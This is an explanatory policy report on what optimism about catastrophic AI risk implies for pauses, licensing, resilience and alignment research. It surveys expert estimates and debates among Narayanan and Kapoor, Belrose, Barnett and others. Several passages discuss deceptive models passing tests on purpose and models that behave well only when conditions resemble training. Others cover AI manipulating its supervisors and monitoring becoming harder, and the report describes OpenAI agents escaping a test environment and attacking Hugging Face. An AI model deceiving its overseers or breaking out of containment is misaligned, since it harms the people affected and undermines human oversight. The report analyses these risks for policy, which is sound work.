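# What optimism about AI risk implies for policy and research

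## What optimism about AI risk means, and how it bears on decisions

Optimism about AI risk is the belief that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or that developers will probably prevent one using known methods. A catastrophe here means mass death, permanent loss of human control, or harm of similar scale, and catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes one. Someone who is optimistic about this risk, called a risk optimist here, may well expect AI to cause other harms, such as putting millions out of work or flooding public life with false information.

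Optimism about AI risk matters in practice because governments and AI companies have to decide how fast to build more capable systems and under what rules. Most of the proposals they are considering concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the argument about catastrophe is about whether alignment will still work once systems are more capable than the people who oversee them.

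In this report, a pause is a halt to training or deploying more capable models, for a set time or until stated conditions hold. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which legal duties such as testing or reporting apply. A compute cap instead forbids training runs above a certain size. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer has no practical way to recall the weights once copies are in circulation.

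### Three views under one name

People reject the case for alarm for different reasons, which lead to different policies. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) sorts the policy debate by what kind of technology each camp takes AI to be. One camp considers AI a "normal technology", a phrase that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor brought into the debate in 2025. On this view, AI resembles steam or electricity. Its effects may be very large, but they arrive over decades, as firms and agencies reorganize around it, and people remain in charge throughout. The camp considers catastrophe improbable because change is gradual enough for people to correct problems. It still worries about models that do well in a pilot and fail in messy conditions, staff who trust them too much, and the spread of cyber and biological capabilities to people who previously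 lacked the skill. Someone who holds this view can therefore want a good deal of regulation, aimed mainly at the settings where people use AI.

People who believe alignment is tractable start from a quite different picture. They may agree that AI will soon surpass humans at most intellectual work, and that a misaligned system that capable could be disastrous. They are optimistic because they see alignment as an engineering problem, which engineers will probably solve in time by testing each model, watching it in use and correcting its faults before they build a stronger one. The Federation of American Scientists did not give this view its own camp. Its "autonomous power" camp includes everyone who expects highly autonomous systems, whether or not they think such systems can be controlled. That is a serious omission for policy, because there is a reason to stop building if alignment is very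 hard, but a reason to fund the research and keep strong models available to researchers if it is tractable.

Others reject the catastrophe debate as a guide to priorities. The federation's "mirage" camp comes close to this position. Its members regard AI as overhyped and see talk of superintelligence as a way to sustain investment. They worry about fraud, a financial bubble, labor exploitation, bias and systems that do not work, and they worry that officials neglect these problems while planning for distant dangers. Calling such people optimists is awkward, since many are gloomy about what AI is already doing and some refuse to put any probability on catastrophe. But like the risk optimists, they conclude that fear of catastrophe should not set policy.

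A person can hold more than one of these positions, but treating them as the same is a mistake because an objection to one may not apply to the others. For example, evidence that AI is advancing quickly weakens the normal-technology view but does little to weaken the belief that alignment is tractable.

### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Among other things, it asks them for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants, 1,321 of whom answered the general form of that question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The gap suggests a long tail of high answers, and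 Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts gathered the answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio (2026), the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median doubled, a more dramatic change than the mean's, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

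The survey has known weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about one researcher in ten replied, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts maintains that critics underestimate how robust the work is. But it drew its sample from authors who published at six leading venues, where the frontier companies now publish less, and Portfolio notes that their employees are therefore probably underrepresented. The answers are also old, predating July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

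Some of those employees have since given their own figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from that autumn. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Because these people chose to speak up, their estimates show what some insiders believe but not how common the belief is. Who chooses to take part can change a result greatly. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5% before anyone had spoken, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

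Equal probabilities may also refer to different events, as with the AI Impacts median and the 10% estimate from experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that these experts, more than 270 in all, gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if no further safeguards appear. Catastrophic harm meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without threatening anyone's survival.

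Language models agree with one another about AI risk more than researchers do. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 models and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He does not treat this as an independent judgment, since the models were probably trained on the published polls. But anyone who asks a chatbot how dangerous AI is will come away with the impression of a consensus that does not exist among researchers.

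### From an estimate to a policy

Even if everyone agreed that the risk of an AI catastrophe was 10%, a government would still not know whether to order a pause, require licenses or leave developers alone. It would also need to judge how much each policy would change the risk, what the policy's downsides would be, and how to weigh the harm of restricting AI too much against the harm of restricting it too little.

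People most often skip the premise about how a policy would affect the risk. The case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce the risk. If a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 4%, the case for it is strong. If it would let less careful developers take the lead and leave the risk at 10% or higher, there is no case for it, however frightening a 10% risk may be. Even a 1% risk can justify a measure that removes most of it and has few drawbacks.

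Estimates of AI risk also differ in what they assume about precautions. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody intervenes. The AI Impacts question doesn't include that assumption, so a researcher who answers 5% may be counting on governments and companies to take precautions. Citing that 5% as proof that the precautions are unnecessary would be circular. Anyone who uses a low estimate to argue for a light policy has to state the assumptions behind it.

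Restrictions on AI can delay medicines, reduce growth and give a licensing office power over an industry, and people who agree about the danger can disagree widely about all of these effects. A government may also restrict a technology that was never going to cause a catastrophe, or fail to restrict one that was. It can compare the expected costs of these two errors, but somebody still has to decide how much worse the second is. The Federation of American Scientists observes that for those who expect autonomous AI, even a low or very uncertain chance of extinction may be enough to make the problem a top priority. Others think this reasoning could be used to justify restricting anything.

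Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei have given similar estimates of AI risk but acted differently. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI turns out catastrophic. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both figures in its argument for a worldwide halt. In 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, while Amodei's company went on building them. Anthropic's public reasoning was that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those at the frontier, which is a claim about what abstaining would achieve rather than how large the danger is.

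Amodei has since changed his position, calling on September 12, 2026 for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, as the Czech site Smartmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Amodei may have raised his estimate of the risk, but a new belief that rivals would also slow down would explain the change equally well.

In larger groups, too, some people want to slow AI development without expecting AI to turn out badly. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29.1% expected it to be bad, yet almost 40% wanted frontier development slowed. Even if every pessimist wanted to slow down, about a tenth of the sample must have wanted to without expecting a bad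 outcome. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which apparently describes the same poll, puts support for slowing or stopping development at more than half. The sample is tiny, and a view of AI's overall effect is not an estimate of catastrophic risk, so the poll is an example of this pattern but not a reliable measure of how common it is.

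### What the two sides disagree about

If the estimate does not settle the policy, it helps to know which premises divide people. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in 2025) examines this question using the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists and technology executives, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third model reconciled the results. The procedure labeled every premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains of argument and accepted 196 without reservation.

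This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of these, the same person could not consistently hold both conclusions. For these pairs, the researchers used the models to look for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled some other point first. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0% and values only 11.1%. Present facts were a larger share of all the premises, at 38.6%.

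Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether superintelligence can be kept under control. LeCun, an AI pioneer, argued that it will emerge gradually, so developers can add guardrails as they go, much as engineers refined the turbojet over decades without first discovering a general principle of safety. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared permanent control of such a system to a perpetual motion machine. Their disagreement stems from different views on whether AI capabilities will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of developing countermeasures applies when a failure would allow no second chance.

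The thousands of pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They come from fewer than 200 conclusions, each used many times, and podcast guests are not a sample of experts. Guests also spend more time on whether the danger is real than on any particular law, so the drawbacks of regulation, and the values used to weigh them, may come up less often than they would before a legislature. Still, the result is encouraging, since research can at least narrow a causal dispute.

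The division into optimists and pessimists fits some speakers badly. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, said that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from excessive capability. Koçak and colleagues had to count this conclusion as both optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety of AI systems. Surprisingly few of the optimistic arguments in their catalog relied on alignment being tractable, and only one chain of argument rested explicitly on alignment succeeding. Several guests relied on human oversight or gradual development, and a more common argument was that AI will lack any drive to dominate because it did not evolve.

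One cluster of arguments in the catalog concerns whether precaution is premature or already overdue. It includes 19 optimistic chains, whose most frequent claims are that other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens, deserve attention first, and that fear of AI leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out more concrete concerns. The most frequent claims in the 13 pessimistic chains are that complacency delays safety work and that the first serious failure may be the last. The researchers give no verdict because they set out to describe the arguments without judging whether they are sound.

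They trace this part of the dispute to different standards of evidence as well as different priorities, which makes it harder to resolve than the rest. The investor Marc Andreessen, another of the guests, dismissed claims of existential risk as untestable. If Yampolskiy is right that there is no second chance, proof strong enough to satisfy Andreessen could arrive too late to use. But if the claims are untestable, as Andreessen says, waiting will never produce that proof, and nobody will know when to lift precautions based on them.

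## The case for resilience over restricting access to AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe governments can prepare for dangerous uses of AI without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they recommend resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. They reject nonproliferation, or limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. Export controls on chips, licenses for developers and bans on open-weight models are all nonproliferation measures.

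### Why they expect people to stay in control

The argument begins with the normal-technology forecast that change will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think this forecast would hold even if AI methods improved very quickly. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

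Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data contained part of the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are old now, but in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades.

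Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI systems can become more capable without gaining power, because people decide what a system has access to. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but deny that this must lead to the loss of human control that many people fear. A developer can limit a system to the files and accounts its task requires, add a circuit breaker that halts it when it passes a safety limit, and make its actions reversible. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person would end up approving everything without looking, or the developer would lose to a less careful competitor.

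This works only if AI does not greatly outperform the people supervising it, who will have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will do little better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which a model talks participants into giving a small bonus to charity, because people often do that willingly. If they are wrong about persuasion, AI could manipulate the people supervising it.

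Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user works in marketing or is trying to steal passwords. Training models to refuse harmful requests deters casual attackers, but the main defenses have to sit downstream of the model, where attackers try to use its output. Defenses against fraudulent email include spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect downstream defenses to help against misaligned AI too, because a well-protected power grid is harder for either a person or a machine to bring down.

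### What they mean by a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true value is zero and that further observation or research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee, so further observation is unlikely to resolve that uncertainty.

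A speculative risk can still be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe and, if it could, a 20% chance that it would. The overall risk is then 10%, but it is speculative because we don't know whether such a catastrophe is possible. That uncertainty is a reason for governments to fund research, but not to wait for the results before acting. Astronomers knew seven years ahead when the asteroid 2024 YR4 might arrive, but nobody knows when research on misalignment would have to be finished.

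Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the risk of misalignment is real, because a system has to handle small tasks well before organizations trust it with larger ones. The classic example of misalignment is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that follows an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources. They argue that such a literal system would fail much earlier, on some small errand, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might pass those early tests on purpose. They consider deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect it.

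This reply assumes that a system can do serious harm only after somebody has trusted it with serious work. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of a test environment, so harm can begin before customers decide how far to trust a system. The attack was far from a catastrophe, and it does not show that one is possible.

### Why they reject nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's most practical objection is that nonproliferation is hard to enforce. The techniques for building capable models are already widely known, and training costs keep falling. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and wealthy states can afford to train their own models, so effective limits would need unprecedented international cooperation. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more data centers, and restrictions would have to become harsher to have the same effect.

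They also object that restricting access would concentrate the market. With fewer companies allowed to build powerful models, more products would depend on the same ones, and an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it everywhere. Something similar happened in the 2000s, when worms spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Safety research would suffer too, because only those companies' employees would have enough access to study the best models closely.

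A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would have a single point of failure. If someone leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one, that society would have little other protection. Defenses spread across hospitals, banks and laboratories don't all fail at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds to restricting access. They believe a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe too poorly grounded to justify such limits.

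### The measures they want instead

Their proposals for building resilience fall into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy against shocks of any kind, especially those that AI weakens, such as the free press and fair labor markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
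3. Preparing particular defenses, such as early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
4. Spreading AI and authority over it more widely, by promoting competition and open model releases, making AI available for defense and dividing oversight among several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that the fourth group could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Containing such a system might require a few closely watched developers and a central authority able to stop them, and the fourth group would produce the opposite. Narayanan and Kapoor still cautiously recommend it, as long as governments are ready to change course.

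The list includes a fair amount of regulation. People who cite the normal-technology view to oppose all AI rules leave out the transparency and reporting duties that Narayanan and Kapoor support.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him the same month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson agrees that AI is changing the labor market slowly, but he thinks its dangers are abnormal because it gains new abilities that even its developers did not expect. He concludes that governments may need extraordinary powers to keep some products off the market.

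Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate but no one has demonstrated. It limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call American export controls on chips a modest step. Restricting open-weight models, or deciding which models a company may offer to customers, would rank much higher.

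These marks measure how intrusive a policy is but not how bad the harm it is meant to prevent would be, so they cannot show that the policy is unjustified. Two people could agree that licensing has all three marks and still disagree about whether it is justified, because one of them thinks going without it carries a small chance of mass death.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue from the history of encryption software. The American government once tried to restrict it, fearing that criminals would use it to hide their messages. The government imposed export controls, proposed giving officials a built-in way to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

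Kapoor and Narayanan's other precedent is software that finds security flaws. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that search programs for flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers still brought down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage.

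The precedent of flaw-finding tools is more relevant than that of encryption, which is mainly a means of protection. But the older tools only found flaws, and a person still needed the skill to carry out the rest of the attack. An AI agent that can also write and carry out the attack removes much of the need for that skill, so the history of the older tools is little help in predicting the effects of such agents.

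Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the weakness of their own proposal. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they call the federal record on it underwhelming. By May 2026, the federal government had not taken concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that restrictions on AI companies appeal to officials partly because a president can impose them alone.

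### Who pays for screening DNA orders

One of the measures they recommend, screening DNA orders, has since become federal policy. Biology laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make sequences to order. Screening requires these companies to check each order for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and to confirm who the customer is. It can stop an attacker whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook.

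On November 5, 2026, the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, explains that anyone with federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution can lose its funding over one researcher's violation.

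The policy has large gaps, the biggest being that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further concerns from the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but do not have to.

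The burden of screening falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Suppliers pay for the checks, university biosafety officers spend time on them, and taxpayers fund NIST, whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford doubted the money would arrive in time for all of NIST's work. Suppliers that screen also have to compete with suppliers that don't, which helps explain why, as NTI reports, major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also finds industry support for codified rules, but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

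Resilience also requires continued funding. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening software in computer tests. According to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times, screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, but the software will need regular updates as new design methods emerge.

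Screening would leave gaps even if it met its proponents' target. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target for the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio of more than 80% of providers screening both orders and customers by 2030. Up to a fifth could still skip one or both checks, and an attacker needs to find only one such provider. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims to keep attackers from easily learning which providers might let an order through.

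By Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria, this policy is fairly extraordinary. It acts in anticipation of harm, it burdens suppliers and laboratories that have attacked no one, and the White House issued it under an executive order. It also depends on a chokepoint, which is what they dislike about nonproliferation. They could fairly answer that DNA, like enriched uranium, is a physical product and so is easier to control than software. But resilience can still restrict people, because it moves some of the restrictions from AI companies to the industries an attacker would have to use.

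### Whether defenders can move fast enough

Slow adoption does not protect against attackers, because a criminal does not have to reorganize a company before using a new tool. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in their reply to Thompson. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

But the defenders they have in mind include schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, the kind of organizations they say take years to adopt anything. If they are right, slow adoption gives attackers an advantage. A hospital can use AI to search its own systems for flaws only if it has staff who know how, and finding a flaw does not help until someone installs the fix. *AI #191*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a leak in autumn 2026 that exposed a critical flaw in PHP, a language behind much of the web, a day before the fix was due. The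 blogger expected many small websites never to recover. This is one commentator's judgment, and the flaw may have had nothing to do with AI, but the case shows how much the timing of a patch matters.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* notes that large companies can pay for their own security and says the foundation plans to direct significant resources to organizations that cannot. This is welcome, but a public hospital needs a budget it can count on, and a charity linked to an AI developer can choose whom to help and when to stop.

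Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and they conclude that governments should use those months to prepare. But a government may get little done in that time, as the DNA policy shows. The White House issued it 15 months after the deadline in the executive order, and it takes full effect only in October 2027, about 26 months after that deadline. Much of the delay was political, and politics could delay a licensing law too. Still, if defenses take years to build and capabilities spread in months, even an imperfect restriction may be worth having because it slows that spread. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this argument when they say that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. But they resist making such controls the main defense, because the controls would have to keep expanding.

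Some critics reject the premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the original essay, treats superintelligence as a serious prospect and calls for urgent progress on governance and alignment. People who hold this view can still support DNA screening and better hospital security. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, have even written a joint paper with Narayanan and Kapoor. But such critics will not accept resilience as a substitute for alignment, because a system much more capable than its human opponents might get around every downstream defense.

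Narayanan and Kapoor have since become more explicit about when their own view would stop applying. In 2025 they rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and saw no need to plan for them. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. On November 10, 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risk and say it must become central, with alignment as one part of a broad portfolio. They also plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of self-improvement. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

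Even with an early warning, a government could reverse some policies more easily than others. It could merge its regulators or end a subsidy for competition, but it could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

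## The case against pausing AI development

Opponents of a pause argue that it could leave the world less safe, and that it might be much harder to end than to begin. They are responding to the argument that pausing is the cautious choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, since a government can lift a pause later.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this case in 2023, after the open letter that Bengio signed called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. She thought a pause would do more harm than good. She also argued that governments don't pause most new technologies, so the people who wanted a pause had to show that its benefits clearly outweighed its harms.

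### Belrose's argument

Belrose's first premise is that alignment research needs strong models to work on. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they watch how it behaves and correct what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have limited this work to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 (2020), when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to test and relied on theory and toy experiments. In her view, they learned very little about aligning powerful AI from that work, and some of it was misleading. She also doubted that a government could stop work on capabilities and leave alignment research alone, because the same training methods often advance both.

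A pause would also store up potential progress, called an overhang, because most proposals would restrict the training of models but not the development of better chips. Belrose assumed that the computation a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. The same money would then buy 16 times as much computation after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the pause ended all at once, capabilities might jump. Belrose attributes almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such jumps, because gradual progress lets developers use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones.

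Her third premise is that AI development would move to less careful people. She expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, whose governments would have economic and military reasons to catch up. The researchers least worried about safety would be the most likely to work there, and illegal laboratories in the pausing countries could rent computers abroad.

A pause that covered every country would avoid this problem, but Belrose opposes that too. She fears that a global authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe. So anyone who proposes a global pause still has to explain what would restrain the authority enforcing it.

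### The white box argument

Belrose is optimistic about alignment partly because a neural network is a "white box", meaning that developers can read and change every number inside it. Parents and teachers cannot do this with a child's brain, yet most children absorb the values of their culture.

Developers use this access whenever they train a model. They choose a measure of good performance, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect it. They then adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that helps most and repeat the process many times, a procedure called gradient descent. Belrose argued that a model could hardly hide anything from this procedure, because the calculation covers everything the network does. She expected training to remove a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan would not help the model score well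 and training tends to favor simple solutions.

But developers can read a number in a model without knowing what it does. Gradient descent corrects only the faults that affect the score in training, so a model that behaves well only in situations like its training could score the same as one that behaves well everywhere. Some who replied to Belrose doubted that researchers had the tools to tell the two apart. White-box access gives developers an advantage over parents raising children, but developers still have to know what to look for. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

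### How a pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett worried less about a short pause than about one that continues indefinitely. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. The estimate is his judgment, which he supports with precedents.

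Some past moratoriums were short, such as the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974. Others became lasting bans, including those on human cloning and nuclear tests above ground. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Regulators can also make rules so strict that they amount to a ban. American law still allows new nuclear plants, yet capacity has been almost flat since 1990.

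Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default. If developers had to prove a new model safe, they would have to show that it wasn't hiding its intentions, and he doubted that anyone could do this in six months, or perhaps even in decades. Meanwhile the overhang would grow, giving governments another reason not to lift the pause.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Barnett expected enforcement to become more intrusive as training got cheaper. He cited an estimate of the brain's computation which suggests that about 10^24 operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. In 2023 that much computation cost roughly $1 million. Better algorithms, which small laboratories can develop, would reduce the amount needed. Barnett concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He accepted that even this might be better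 than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that one was imminent.

Another contributor to the same debate answered that governments could also ban research on AI hardware and algorithms, which would keep training expensive and be easier than building a police state. Such a ban would still mean policing ordinary research. The argument about proof is weaker than it looks, because if developers still cannot show that a model is safe after years of work, a government may be right to extend the pause. Whether the extension is a mistake depends on how dangerous the model would have been, which the two sides already dispute.

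### Iterative deployment

Optimists instead favor iterative deployment, in which a developer corrects the faults that appear in one model's use before releasing a stronger one. The developer can also withdraw the model if something goes badly wrong. OpenAI's Sam Altman defended this approach in an interview with Lex Fridman, saying he knew no way to solve alignment except by iterating, learning early and limiting the number of problems people have to get right on the first attempt.

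Iterative deployment gives researchers the feedback that Belrose thinks a pause would take away. Users also find problems that nobody thought to test for. But it works only if each step is small and failures show up while they are still small enough to correct. A company under pressure from rivals may release the next model before it understands the last one. Because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, iterative deployment also fits poorly with the open releases that many risk optimists favor.

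### Pausing later, or for longer

One can accept Belrose's first premise and still want a later pause. The contributor who answered Barnett proposed a conditional pause, which would begin when a model reached a stated level of danger. For example, regulators might test whether an AI agent can copy itself and survive without help, using tasks from the evaluation group ARC Evals. If the agent completed 80% of the tasks with 80% reliability, the developer would have to stop making it more capable until the developer could show that the risk would not arise.

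Researchers would then have stronger models to study during the pause, and more people might support it, since no one would have to give up what they were already doing. This contributor took the overhang and the race with less cautious developers seriously, but thought both were less bad than continuing to build a model that looked very dangerous. However, the condition could be met too late. Treaties take years to negotiate, so another participant wanted governments to start at once, before the tests showed danger.

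Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that the necessary protections would take years to build. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within a few years at more than 10%. He thought that securing models against theft could take years, and that nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed for alignment would come. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate global pause covering hardware and algorithms as well as large training runs. Developers would then resume in small steps, taking each one only when it was clear how to do so with negligible catastrophic risk.

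He was much less sure about the partial pauses that politics might produce. He thought a moratorium passed by American legislators with broad public support would probably be good, even without international enforcement at first. He thought one imposed by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next administration was likely to reverse it. He also feared very fast progress after a badly designed pause, so he and Belrose disagree less about overhangs than about whether ordinary development leaves enough time to prepare.

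### How large the jump would be

Belrose's figures of 16 and 256 assume very long pauses. At the same rate, hardware would improve by only about 15% during a six-month pause. Software would add more. Barnett cited an estimate that in computer vision, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every nine months. If that held for AI in general and the pause did nothing to slow it, developers would have about 1.8 times as much effective computation after six months, counting both hardware and software. Over a decade, the same assumptions would make the software gain far larger than the hardware gain.

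Most of this progress would have happened anyway. The danger is that it would all arrive at once, and a government could reduce that danger by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages. Belrose agreed that a gradual exit from the pause would help, but she expected politics to make the exit rushed, especially if countries outside the pause were catching up.

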